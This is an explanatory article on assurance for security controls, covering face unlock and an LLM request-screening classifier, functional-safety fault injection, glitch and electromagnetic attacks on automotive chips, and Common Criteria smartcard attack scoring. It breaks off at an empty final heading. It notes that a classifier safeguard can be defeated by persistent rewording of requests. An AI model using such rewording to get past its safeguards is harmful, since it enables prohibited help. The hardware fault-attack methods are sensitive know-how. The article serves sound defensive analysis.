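# Assurance methods for security controls in learned systems

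## Security controls, learned systems and what assurance means

A security control is a mechanism, such as a door lock or a password prompt, that prevents, detects or limits an unwanted action by an attacker. The shortest definition in NIST's *security control*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is "a protection measure for a system". Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, defines assurance as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security requirements. Two engineering disciplines have worked out how to produce such grounds. Functional safety deals with protective functions that must work despite equipment faults, and security certification deals with products that must withstand deliberate attack.

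Both disciplines developed around controls that people designed rule by rule. Some controls now get their behaviour from data instead. A learned control is a security control whose decisions come from a model trained on examples. It makes mistakes at some rate even when every part works as built.

### Three controls

The smartcards that US federal employees carry as identity badges check PIN. Under NIST's *Interfaces for Personal Identity Verification* (2024), the PIN has six to eight digits and the card keeps a retry counter. Each wrong PIN lowers the counter by one, a correct PIN restores it, and at zero the card refuses any further comparison. The counter may start no higher than ten. Somebody who finds a card with a randomly chosen six-digit PIN therefore gets at most ten tries at a million possibilities, a chance of 1 in 100,000. (Owners who pick their birthday do worse.)

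A phone's face unlock does the same job with a learned control, so nobody wrote a rule for which facial features identify the owner. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the phone projects thousands of dots onto the face to build a depth map, takes an infrared image, converts both into a mathematical representation and compares this with the data stored at enrolment. Additional neural networks check for masks and other forgeries.

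The third control screens requests to a language model. A company that offers such a model can put a classifier, often a smaller model, in front of it. The classifier scores how likely each request is to seek prohibited help, such as instructions for making a weapon, and the system blocks requests that score above a set threshold. Controls that keep an AI model from helping with misuse are called safeguards.

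### Missed attacks, false alarms and the threshold

A PIN matches or it does not. Face unlock and the request classifier produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the score triggers a decision. Two errors follow. A missed attack is an unwanted action that the control lets through; a false alarm is a legitimate action that it stops. If $s(x)$ is the classifier's score for a request $x$ and $t$ is the threshold, then

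- missed-attack rate = $P(s(x) < t \mid x \text{ is an attack})$
- false-alarm rate = $P(s(x) \ge t \mid x \text{ is legitimate})$

Raising $t$ lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the missed-attack rate. Unless the score separates attacks from legitimate requests perfectly, no choice of $t$ brings both rates to zero. On a phone the direction is reversed, because a high score means a good match and unlocks the device. A stranger who scores above the threshold is a missed attack, and an owner who scores below it is a false alarm.

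Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier sees a million requests a day, of which 100 are prohibited. At a low threshold it misses 5% of the prohibited requests and blocks 1% of the legitimate ones, so it lets 5 attacks through and refuses about 10,000 legitimate requests. At a higher threshold it misses 20% and blocks 0.1%, so it lets 20 attacks through and refuses about 1,000 legitimate requests. Even the higher threshold produces about 12 wrong refusals for each correct one, because attacks are so rare. A missed-attack rate means little on its own, since a classifier could miss no attacks by blocking every request. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert report, describes the same difficulty for a vehicle's detector of conditions outside its design limits, where engineers need an operating point that catches essentially every departure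 without too many false alarms.

A retry limit makes it easier to keep strangers out without locking out the owner. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* describes a limit of five failed matches, after which the device requires a passcode. An owner whom the camera rejects can still type the passcode, but a stranger cannot keep presenting faces.

### Faults and attacks

Controls fail for different reasons, and the reason determines which tests are useful. A random fault, such as a transistor wearing out or a stray particle flipping a bit in memory, affects one copy of a product at an unpredictable moment. Engineers can estimate how often random faults happen by observing many copies, and a second, independent component protects against them. A systematic fault is a design error present in every copy. Adding a spare of the same design does not protect against it, because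 the spare fails under the same conditions.

An attacker searches for ways to make a system fail, and may exploit a systematic fault or cause a fault on purpose. In both cases, the probability of that failure in normal use is irrelevant.

Security chips made by Infineon carried a systematic fault for about 14 years. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, traced it to one step in the digital signature calculation that took more or less time depending on a secret number. The chips still produced valid signatures, so counting malfunctions in the field would not have exposed the fault, and about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria also missed it. Roche worked out Infineon's method on a programmable smartcard with a similar chip, then applied the attack to the YubiKey 5Ci, a token that people use to log in to websites. A few minutes of electromagnetic measurements on the opened token,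 followed by about a day of computation, yielded the secret key, which is enough to clone the token. A given owner had almost no chance of suffering this failure before Roche's work, but afterwards anyone who knew the attack and had the equipment could cause it at will, given a few minutes alone with an affected token.

Deliberately caused faults can defeat even a security control that fits on a page. In *VerifyPIN 2 results*, Crohen, Dureuil and colleagues (2016) simulated faults in a benchmark PIN check made up of a 14-line routine and a short comparison function. The check already included some countermeasures, but one fault at the right moment made it accept a wrong PIN.

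The errors of a learned control do not fit neatly into this scheme. Every copy of a classifier with the same trained weights gives the same request the same score, apart from small numerical differences, so a wording that gets past one copy gets past all of them. The error is therefore systematic in origin. People still quote it as a rate, as though it were random, which is legitimate as long as chance determines which requests arrive. When an attacker chooses the requests, the rate no longer describes the risk.

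### Why nobody can test every input

A tester could try almost every possible input to the PIN check. There are $10^6 + 10^7 + 10^8$, or 111 million, possible PINs of six to eight digits. With the retry counter switched off, trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 31 hours.

Text inputs, by contrast, are too numerous to test exhaustively. With only the 26 lower-case letters and the space, a message of 100 characters, about the length of a longish sentence, can take $27^{100}$ forms, roughly $10^{143}$. A machine that tested a trillion messages per second for a billion years would finish all the messages of 19 characters but not all those of 20. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but an attacker can still send them. Even if only two characters made sense at each position, there would be $2^{100}$ sensible messages of 100 characters, about $10^{30}$, and the same machine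 would need 40 billion years to test them.

Testers can cope with the huge input spaces of ordinary software because the code gives them a reason to let one input stand for many others. The PIN check runs every digit through the same loop, so a tester who has read the loop needs only a handful of cases. Testers of learned controls lack this reason. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) describe a "semantic gap" in which no specification sets out which output belongs to which input, so nobody can trace a requirement to the part of the system that fulfils it. The training examples serve as the specification, as the National Academies put it, and they are always incomplete. Safety then depends on assuming that responses vary smoothly, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between theirs.

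One good reason to doubt that assumption is arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 50,000 pixel values, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where each pixel runs from 0 to 1 and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out and shifts the score by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can move every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, which shifts it by 5. A person would struggle to see either change. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many of them behave much like one when the input changes only slightly. So a tester who adds random noise to an image can find no failures even when an attacker can immediately find one with equally small changes.

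Another reason is that a model can rely on the wrong feature. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. For such a system, a photo of a dog in a snowy garden is far from one of a dog on a lawn, even if a person would consider them similar. With text, it is unclear what "nearby" should even mean. Adding the word "not" reverses a request by changing one word, while translating the request into Finnish changes nearly every character without changing what is asked.

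### Three kinds of claim

No one can check everything, so the people who vouch for a control make one of three kinds of limited claim. Evidence for one kind is seldom evidence for another.

The most familiar kind of claim is a failure rate on expected inputs. Functional-safety engineers sort such rates into grades called safety integrity levels. A finite test can support only an upper limit on the rate, at a stated level of confidence. Apple makes a claim of this kind for Face ID, stating that the probability that a random person could unlock someone's phone is below 1 in 1 million, or up to 1 in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances. Apple adds that the probability is higher for twins, for siblings who look like the owner and for children under 13. The failure rate can also rise when the population changes after testing. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging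 system that is trained on patients at a university hospital and then used on military veterans or rural patients. A low failure rate also does not measure how long a determined person would need to defeat the control. A classifier could miss only one in 10,000 of the prohibited requests that ordinary users type and still be defeated by someone who spends an afternoon rewording a request.

Certifiers of smartcards therefore make claims about effort. Common Criteria uses the term attack potential for the effort needed to exploit a weakness, which depends on factors such as the attacker's expertise, resources and window of opportunity. A product can meet such a claim and still have weaknesses. The standard calls a weakness residual if only an attacker stronger than the expected one could exploit it. Roche applied similar reasoning to the attack he discovered. Because it takes physical access,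 expensive equipment and skill, he advised people to keep using the affected tokens rather than log in without one. The weak spot of an effort claim is that it relies on capable people having looked for an easier attack and not found one. The 80 evaluations of the Infineon chips show how much such a search can miss.

A proof over a defined set of inputs avoids both problems because it covers every input in the set, including those an attacker would pick. For an image classifier, it might show that no change to a particular picture below a given total size alters the label. However, a sticker on a road sign or a change of weather can fall well outside the defined set, and the National Academies judged in 2025 that the sets these methods can handle are highly restrictive and that the methods do not scale to large networks. Nobody can write such a proof for the request classifier, because there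 is no mathematical definition of "every request for help with a weapon".

### Who checks, and what a certificate covers

A buyer relying on security controls needs to know that they are both sufficient and correct, which Common Criteria treats as separate questions. Controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats when working as the developer claims, and correct if they do work as claimed. Many buyers lack the expertise to judge either and would rather not take the developer's word, so certification divides the work among three parties. The developer builds the product and supplies the evidence. An independent laboratory examines and attacks the product and writes a technical report with a verdict. A certification body, usually a public institution such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), supervises the laboratories and issues the certificate.

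European law gives a similar outside role to a "notified body" when a safety component in machinery relies on machine learning. A national authority must first approve each body for the work, and Locherer and colleagues pass on a warning that there may be too few notified bodies.

The certificate applies to a target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory examined. The target may be only a small part of what is sold, such as a single chip or one application on a phone, and under Common Criteria nobody should present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. Everything outside the boundary counts as environment. The developer states what the environment has to provide, such as secure premises for generating keys, but the laboratory does not check that it does. The boundary can be as specific as a chip's design step. One 2025 record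 in the index sec-certs names nine Infineon chip identifiers "in the design step G12". New software can also require a new certificate. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that, after Roche's disclosure, some products certified by the BSI apparently had to go through certification again because they met the criteria only with updated software.

For a learned control, the boundary has to include the trained weights, the threshold and the retry limit, since changing any of them changes how often attacks succeed. Face unlock is a harder case because, as Apple explains, Face ID refines its stored data about the owner's face with use, so the data behind each decision keep changing after a laboratory has finished its tests. Unless the target includes the updating process and the laboratory tests it too, the certificate describes the phone only as it was on the day of enrolment.

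## Testing safety controls with injected faults

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for functional safety, and the standards for machinery, process plants and nuclear power build on it. Engineers who follow it accept that equipment will sometimes break. They work out how often a protective function can be allowed to fail, estimate how often it will fail, and deliberately break parts of it to see whether its own checks detect the fault. A good result in a safety test does not necessarily mean a system is secure, even though attackers also cause faults deliberately. In 2017 two researchers tested car chips with the highest safety rating against such attacks, and the chips did badly.

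### From a hazard to a required grade

Take a chemical reactor in which the pressure can run away. A sensor measures the pressure, and when it climbs too high a controller closes a valve on the feed line. (The figures in this example are invented.) The hazard analysis first leaves the shut-off out. Engineers estimate that the pressure would run away once in ten years and that the explosion would kill people. The operator can tolerate such an explosion at most once in 10,000 years. The shut-off may therefore fail on no more than one in 1,000 of the occasions when the plant needs it:

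$$\frac{10^{-4}\ \text{explosions per year}}{10^{-1}\ \text{demands per year}} = 10^{-3}\ \text{failures per demand}$$

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels for such requirements.

| SIL | Average failure probability per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

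The middle column applies to functions that a plant needs at most once a year, and the right-hand column applies to functions it needs more often or continuously. The reactor's shut-off needs SIL 3.

### Failure modes, coverage and the failure probability

Engineers then list the ways each part can fail. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the valve open when the pressure rises out of control. It is safe if it closes the valve when nothing is wrong, which interrupts production but hurts nobody. Failure rates come from field records and component handbooks. The equipment's self-checks detect many dangerous failures and raise an alarm before they cause harm.

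| Dangerous failure | Rate per hour | Automatic check | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading sticks at a normal value | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ | Alarm if the reading stops fluctuating | 95% |
| Controller never sends the command to close | 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ | Self-tests of the processor and memory | 90% |
| Valve sticks open | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ | Controller closes the valve part-way every day | 85% |

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that these checks detect. If $\lambda_i$ is the rate of dangerous failure $i$ and $c_i$ the share of it detected, then

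$$DC = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i c_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i} = \frac{0.76 + 0.36 + 0.68}{2.0} = 90\%$$

Of the $2 \times 10^{-6}$ dangerous failures an hour, a tenth go undetected, so $\lambda_{DU} = 2 \times 10^{-7}$. An undetected failure stays hidden until technicians next test the whole shut-off from sensor to valve. If they do so at intervals of $T$ hours and failures happen at random moments, a failure stays hidden for $T/2$ on average. The average failure probability per demand is the share of time that the shut-off spends broken. With yearly tests, $T$ is 8,760 hours:

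$$PFD_{avg} \approx \frac{\lambda_{DU} \, T}{2} = \frac{2 \times 10^{-7} \times 8760}{2} \approx 8.8 \times 10^{-4}$$

This is within the SIL 3 range. The approximation holds for a single channel, meaning one with no spare, as long as $\lambda_{DU} T$ is far below 1. It leaves out repair time for detected failures, which adds only about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ if each repair takes eight hours.

Suppose the operator stops the daily valve movement because it disturbs production. The remaining electrical check on the valve's wiring detects 10% of the valve's dangerous failures. Overall coverage drops to 60%, $\lambda_{DU}$ rises to $8 \times 10^{-7}$ and the failure probability becomes $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$, which is in the SIL 2 range. The expected frequency of explosions rises from once in 11,400 years to about once in 2,900, although the plant's parts break no more often than before.

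### Why a good number does not earn the grade

The calculation assumes that the yearly test finds every hidden failure. If the test finds only 90% of them, and the rest persist until an overhaul after ten years, the shut-off's average failure probability rises from $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to about $1.7 \times 10^{-3}$, which is too high for SIL 3.

Partly because such estimates are fragile, IEC 61508 also limits the grade that a design may claim, whatever its calculated failure probability. The usual limit depends on the safe failure fraction, the share of a part's failures that are either safe or detected:

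$$SFF = \frac{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

Here $\lambda_S$ is the rate of safe failures and $\lambda_{DD}$ the rate of detected dangerous ones. For a complex part without a spare, such as anything containing a microprocessor, a fraction below 60% earns no SIL at all. A fraction from 60% to 90% allows SIL 1, from 90% to 99% SIL 2, and from 99% upwards SIL 3. That ceiling fits the remark in Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ* that a single programmable system can reach SIL 3 at best. If the reactor's controller has as many safe failures as dangerous ones, its safe failure fraction is 95%, so the shut-off can claim no more than SIL 2 despite a failure probability in the SIL 3 range. To get SIL 3, the designers would have to add a second controller or raise the detection of the controller's dangerous failures from 90% to 98%. (The standard also offers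 a route that relies on better field data.)

The safe failure fraction is a crude measure because a designer can raise the controller's fraction from 95% to almost 97% by doubling the rate of needless shutdowns, without preventing any dangerous failure.

Both limits concern random faults, but safety integrity has to cover systematic failures, such as those caused by software, as well as random hardware failures, as IEC (2022) explains in an introduction to the standard. The standard addresses systematic failures through requirements on how people work. Developers must trace each requirement to a test, review the design and control changes. Tables list software techniques and how strongly the standard recommends each at each SIL, and IEC (2010), the part of the standard with guidance on applying it, gives worked examples of their use. Assessors then check the records. Software therefore counts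 as developed for SIL 3 if its developers used the methods prescribed for that level, even if nobody has measured a failure probability of $10^{-3}$.

A learned control's errors are also systematic, so its missed-attack rate cannot simply replace $\lambda_{DU}$ in the formula. The errors do not appear at random times during the year, and a yearly test does not repair them.

### How a fault-injection campaign measures coverage

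The 90% coverage of the controller's self-tests needs evidence. Ordinary testing provides little, because working hardware doesn't trigger the checks for broken hardware. *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard* says the car industry's safety standard highly recommends fault injection at its upper grades because this method can test safety measures that normal operation never triggers.

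Engineers usually inject the faults into a simulation of the chip before it is manufactured. They begin with a fault model, which defines what counts as a fault. *Fault Injection Analysis for Automotive Safety and Security* (Kumar, Mouallem and Mazzawi), a presentation from a company that sells simulation tools, uses two models for safety work. A permanent fault holds a signal at 0 or 1, and a transient fault flips one stored bit, as a particle strike might. Applying each model at every relevant place in the circuit produces the fault list.

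Engineers can classify many of the listed faults without simulation. They mark the signals where a wrong value could cause harm and the signals that raise an alarm, then trace which faults could reach which signals. If a fault can cause harm but cannot reach an alarm, they count it as undetected. If it cannot cause harm by itself, they set it aside, though it may still matter if it disables an alarm. Faults that can reach both kinds of signal need simulation, because only running the circuit shows whether the alarm responds.

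The remaining list of faults can still be enormous. In *FPGA-based Fault Emulation for Safety-Critical ICs*, Lohar injected them into a reprogrammable chip that behaves like the design under test. It tested up to a million faults in less than three hours and ran 296 times as fast as simulation, which would need about five weeks at that ratio. The alternative is to test only a sample of the faults. The effect of a transient fault depends on when it occurs as well as where, since a flipped bit does no harm if the program is about to overwrite it. Kumar and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 injections at different times for each flip-flop, the circuit element that stores one bit. If 5 of 100 flips reach a critical output, that flip-flop contributes a twentieth of its raw fault rate to the chip's failure rate. Designers can then use extra silicon to harden only the flip-flops that contribute most.

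In each run, the fault either disappears without effect, triggers an alarm in time, triggers one too late, or reaches a critical output without any alarm. Timing matters because a brake controller that reports a fault after the car has swerved has not prevented the swerve. Kumar and colleagues give example time budgets ranging from a quarter of a millisecond to 100 milliseconds.

Coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the checks detect in time, with each fault weighted by how often it occurs naturally. Suppose all faults are equally common and a random sample contains 10,000 dangerous ones, of which the checks detect 9,920. The estimated coverage is 99.2%, plus or minus 0.17 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin accounts only for sampling error, not for a fault model that leaves out real faults or a simulated program that uses the chip differently from the program in the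 finished product.

### ASIL D and lockstep processors

ISO 26262 adapts functional safety to road vehicles. Its grades, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), run from A to D and depend on how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure matters, and whether the driver could still keep control. Kumar and colleagues take the example of a headlight failing on a narrow, winding country road at night. ASIL D is the highest grade and has three numerical targets for hardware:

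- The single-point fault metric must be at least 99%. It is the share of the total fault rate left after subtracting faults that can cause harm on their own without the checks stopping them.
- The latent-fault metric must be at least 90%. Of the fault rate that remains, it is the share left after subtracting faults that stay unnoticed and cause harm only in combination with another fault, such as a broken alarm.
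- Random hardware faults must violate the safety goal less than $10^{-8}$ times an hour.

In symbols, if $\lambda$ is the total fault rate of the safety-related hardware, $\lambda_{SP}$ the rate of harmful single faults that escape the checks and $\lambda_L$ the rate of latent faults, then

$$SPFM = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{SP}}{\lambda} \qquad LFM = 1 - \frac{\lambda_L}{\lambda - \lambda_{SP}}$$

People often shorten the first target to "99% diagnostic coverage", as Kumar and colleagues do. The two differ slightly, because harmless faults improve the single-point metric even if no check detects them. The hourly target is strict for one car, but a fleet of ten million cars, each driven for an hour a day, could meet it and still have about 36 such failures a year.

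The same calculations apply to security chips used in cars. Siemens' *Rambus RT-640 road to ISO 26262 certification* reports a fault-injection campaign on a chip component that protects a vehicle's cryptographic keys and software. The component reached 91.9% on the single-point metric and 75% on the latent-fault metric, enough for ASIL B, which requires 90% and 60%. These percentages do not measure how well the component's anti-tamper features work.

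Reaching 99% with self-tests alone is hard because a processor can fail in so many ways. Many ASIL D chips therefore use lockstep, in which two processor cores execute the same instructions and a comparator checks that their outputs match. If one core fails, the outputs differ, and a separate block of hardware puts the device into a safe state, for instance by resetting it. The comparator can fail too, so designers duplicate it, as a product manager at the chipmaker Freescale explains in Electronic Specifier's *Safety-critical MCUs*.

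Lockstep fails if the same disturbance changes both cores in the same way, which is called a common-cause failure. In one Texas Instruments chip that Electronic Specifier describes, the second core is at least 100 micrometres from the first, mirrored and rotated, so that a local defect is unlikely to affect both in the same way. The cores still share a clock and a power supply. Infineon's *32-bit TriCore™ AURIX™ TC3xx microcontroller* names the clock as a potential source of common-cause failures and describes separate monitors for the supply voltages.

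Safety mechanisms could reasonably be expected to stop attackers too. *Security vs Functional Safety*, by the chipmaker NXP, argues that hardware that detects a random voltage spike reacts the same way to one caused by an attacker, so the safety mechanism also serves as a countermeasure.

### Attacking chips with the highest safety rating

Wiersma and Pareja tested that expectation on two modern microcontrollers rated ASIL D. The programme of FDTC (2017), a workshop on fault attacks, lists their work as *Safety != security* and also credits Marc Witteman. In the laboratory, they characterised how the chips respond to glitches, which are brief disturbances that make a processor miscalculate. They also tested a setting closer to a real attack, targeting the debugging interface, a port through which engineers can inspect and control a chip during development. Manufacturers lock this port before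 selling a product, because anyone who can use it may be able to copy the firmware or read secret keys.

The safety mechanisms did not adequately protect the chips in either setting. *An Approach for Building Security Resilience in AUTOSAR Based Safety Critical Systems* describes the attacks as power glitches that made the processor skip instructions without the lockstep mechanism detecting them. The researchers' summary of a SHA2017 talk, *Automotive microcontrollers. Safety != Security* (2017), adds that they unlocked the debugging port of an ASIL D chip. Skipping a single instruction can defeat a security check. If the processor skips the branch that follows a failed comparison, it continues as though the comparison had succeeded.

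Lockstep can miss such a glitch in several ways. The glitch may corrupt an instruction before it reaches the cores, in which case both execute the same wrong instruction and their outputs match. It may also hit hardware outside the cores, such as the circuitry that configures the chip, where comparing the two cores' outputs offers no protection. Wiersma and Pareja attacked the device configuration system of recent PowerPC microcontrollers, according to Pozzobon, Weiss and colleagues.

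Each of the two setups took about a week to prepare. Once Wiersma and Pareja had found good settings for the glitch, they could repeat an attack in less than an hour. Although the attack requires physical access, a key or a copy of the firmware taken from one chip can help an attacker prepare a remote attack on other vehicles.

The results from two chips show that the highest safety rating, ASIL D, does not guarantee resistance to fault attacks, but two chips are too few to estimate what share of ASIL D products a glitch would compromise. Wiersma and Pareja concluded only that the safety mechanisms are insufficient on their own and that manufacturers need to add countermeasures designed for attacks.

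### What an attacker does with the remaining faults

Pozzobon, Weiss and colleagues (2023) show in *Fuzzy Fault Injection Attacks Against Secure Automotive Bootloaders* how much of the search for a working fault a machine can do. Their main target was a Volkswagen gateway, a computer that passes messages between a car's internal networks. Repair shops can write new software into its memory, and the gateway checks the software's digital signature before running it. The researchers wrote their own unsigned code into the memory and used an electromagnetic pulse to make the processor jump to it, past the signature check. The attack also worked on a BMW gateway.

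A computer-controlled milling machine, with a coil in place of the drill, positioned the pulse to within a hundredth of a millimetre. The researchers had to find the coil's type and its position in three dimensions, along with the strength, length and timing of the pulse. A genetic algorithm started with random combinations of these settings, scored each by the error it caused, and generated new combinations from the best. For comparison, the researchers also let the machine choose settings at random, and 9 of 10,256,642 random pulses produced the jump they wanted, or roughly one in 1.1 million.

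More than 99.9999% of the random pulses failed to produce the dangerous outcome, which would encourage a safety engineer but only inconvenience an attacker. At an assumed pace of one pulse a second, an unattended machine choosing settings at random would succeed about every 13 days, and the attacker could then concentrate on the settings that worked. The chip's sensitivity also varied greatly from place to place. A pulse over one small area had a 90% chance of resetting the chip immediately, so an attacker would learn to aim elsewhere.

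Diagnostic coverage is an average weighted by natural fault rates. A chip whose checks miss one of a million equally common dangerous faults has 99.9999% coverage. But if the missed fault unlocks the debugging port and an attacker can cause it at will, the chip has almost no protection against that attacker. Security depends on whether any exploitable fault remains, and how hard it is to find and trigger.

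Some attacks rely on faults so unlikely to occur by chance that the fault list omits them. The chance that two particles flip the same bit in both copies of a duplicated circuit at nearly the same moment is negligible, so a safety campaign can reasonably concentrate on single faults. Kumar and colleagues describe this double fault as an attack on duplicated encryption hardware. Both copies produce the same wrong result, so the comparator finds a match and the chip outputs it. Hoffmann, Schellenberg and Paar (2021) note in *ARMORY* that researchers have demonstrated two useful faults at once with a two-beam laser station.

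Outcomes also have to be interpreted differently when an attacker causes the faults. In a safety campaign, a fault with no effect on the output is harmless, but an attacker can sometimes learn a secret from it. If forcing a stored bit to 0 changes nothing, the bit was probably 0 already, and with enough such observations an attacker may be able to reconstruct a key. Detecting faults also gives less protection against an attacker. A reset is a good response to a random fault, because the same fault is unlikely to recur soon, but an attacker will try again. The apparatus that Pozzobon and colleagues built included a power supply to restart the gateway between attempts. If a chip detects 99% of an attacker's glitches and resets each time, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average. To stop this, a chip has to record the attempts, much as a smartcard counts wrong PINs. Hoffmann and colleagues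 describe designs that count detected faults and delete the secret keys after a set number.

NXP's argument is right about the individual spike, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the chip is secure. A voltage monitor catches a clumsy attacker's spike, but a patient attacker keeps changing the spike until the monitor misses it. NXP's presentation also suggests repeating a test after a random delay. This is a better defence because attackers then have to hit two moments and cannot predict the second. Hoffmann and colleagues simulated every possible fault of several kinds in the final machine code of two programs, one for encryption and one that checks software at start-up, and found that protection against one type of fault could greatly increase the number of openings for another.

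Exhaustive simulation suits security evaluation because it looks for any exploitable fault instead of averaging over faults. CEA-List's *Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks* reports that the French research institute and Graz University of Technology analyzed a chip's design to demonstrate that a processor and its start-up code withstand such attacks, which it calls a world first. Such a demonstration covers only the faults in its model, so physical testing is still needed for other faults that an attacker may be able to cause. The most useful results of physical testing are those that the ASIL D metrics don't include, such as the week that Wiersma and Pareja needed to prepare an attack and the hour or less they needed to repeat it. Smartcard evaluators convert figures like these into a score.

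## Rating attacks by the effort they need

Smartcard laboratories give each attack points for the time, skill and other resources it takes. A product reaches the level its developer claims if every attack the laboratory finds scores above a threshold. The scoring is one step in a Common Criteria evaluation, and the earlier steps determine which attacks receive a score.

### From the security target to a verdict

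The developer first writes a security target, which defines the product under evaluation, its claimed security functions, the assumptions about its surroundings and the assurance level the developer wants. The assurance level determines how much information the laboratory's evaluators see. According to a guide by IPA, Japan's agency for promoting information technology, evaluators at EAL1, the lowest of seven levels, examine only a description of the product's external interfaces. From EAL2 they also see the internal design, and from EAL4 the source code.

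Evaluators read these documents, note where the design could go wrong, and search for weaknesses there. They then exclude any weakness that the stated assumptions rule out. For example, if the security target assumes that a server is in a locked room, they exclude attacks that begin with physical tampering. They also exclude flaws that leave the claimed functions intact, so a bug that lets anyone crash the product may not affect the verdict.

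For each remaining weakness, the evaluators plan an attack, estimate its score and try it on the product in a penetration test. They can skip the test if the attack would obviously take more effort than could be expected of the attacker the product is claimed to resist. If the attack works, they recalculate the score from the actual effort.

A product can pass evaluation even if an attack on it succeeds. IPA gives the example of an expert who adapts an attack tool from the internet and succeeds within two weeks. On the general Common Criteria scale, this attack scores 2 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for the modified tool, 12 in all. Up to EAL3, a product only has to withstand attacks worth up to 9 points, so one with this weakness would pass. At EAL4 the limit is 13, so it would fail.

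AVA_VAN, the standard's component for vulnerability analysis, sets these limits. It has five levels, and a developer can claim a higher one than the chosen EAL includes. For example, BSI (2024) certified an Infineon security chip for computers at "EAL4+" with AVA_VAN.4, whereas plain EAL4 includes only AVA_VAN.3. A buyer who worries about attackers should look at the AVA_VAN level first. The draft European standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) sets the level at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

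### The scoring table for smartcards

For smartcards and similar devices, evaluators in the EU's certification scheme replace the general scale with a finer one, set out in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Version 2 came out in February 2025 with a notice that it was not yet binding. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) has since made it applicable to certifications that begin on or after 29 December 2025, while those already under way may keep using the earlier version.

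Evaluators score each attack twice, once for identification and once for exploitation. Identification covers devising the attack, showing that it works, and writing a script that describes every step. Exploitation covers repeating the attack on another copy of the product, and evaluators assume that someone else does this using the script.

| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
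| Time | Under an hour: 0/0. Under a day: 1/3. Under a week: 2/4. Under a month: 3/6. Over a month: 5/8 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0/0. Proficient: 2/2. Expert: 5/4. Experts in several fields: 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0/0. Restricted: 2/2. Sensitive: 4/3. Critical: 6/5. Most closely guarded of all (critical+): 9/not practical |
| Samples of the product | Under 10: 0/0. Under 30: 1/2. Under 100: 2/4. Over 100: 3/6 |
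| Equipment | None: 0/0. Standard: 1/2. Specialised: 3/4. Bespoke: 5/6. Several kinds of bespoke: 7/8 |

ENISA defines levels of expertise, information and equipment. Experts can invent an attack or redesign a complex one, while proficient attackers follow a procedure and adjust the settings in the way a manual would describe. Developers share restricted information with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, but only a few individuals know critical+ information. ENISA classes equipment mainly by the price of each item, as standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that.

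Suppose an expert needs three weeks, restricted information, 20 cards and a laser workstation to find a way to make a card accept a wrong PIN. A proficient attacker with the expert's script can then repeat the attack in an afternoon.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
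| Samples | Under 30: 1 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 14 | 9 |

The evaluators add the two totals, get 23 and look up the result:

| Score of the cheapest attack | The product resists attackers with | Highest level it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
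| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

With 23 points, the card resists only Enhanced-Basic attackers and falls 8 points short of High. The glitch attacks that Wiersma and Pareja carried out on ASIL D car chips would do far worse on this scale. A week of an expert's time with a standard glitching workstation comes to about 8 points for identification. Repeating the attack in under an hour adds about 4, so the total of roughly 12 would earn no rating at all. (Those chips aren't smartcards, so the table doesn't formally apply to them.)

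Evaluators can also rate an attack as not practical, which counts as High whatever the other factors. This depends on what the attacker wants. If a bank deactivates a card's keys within days of a reported loss, a thief who needs a week to extract them gains nothing. If the card holds a key that the whole system shares, an attack can be worthwhile even if it takes a year. An attack can also use up too many cards. For a production run of $n$ cards, identification becomes impractical once it needs

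$$\min\left(2000,\ \frac{n}{1+(\log_{10} n)^2}\right)$$

samples, which is 1,025 cards for a run of 20,000.

### What a published script changes

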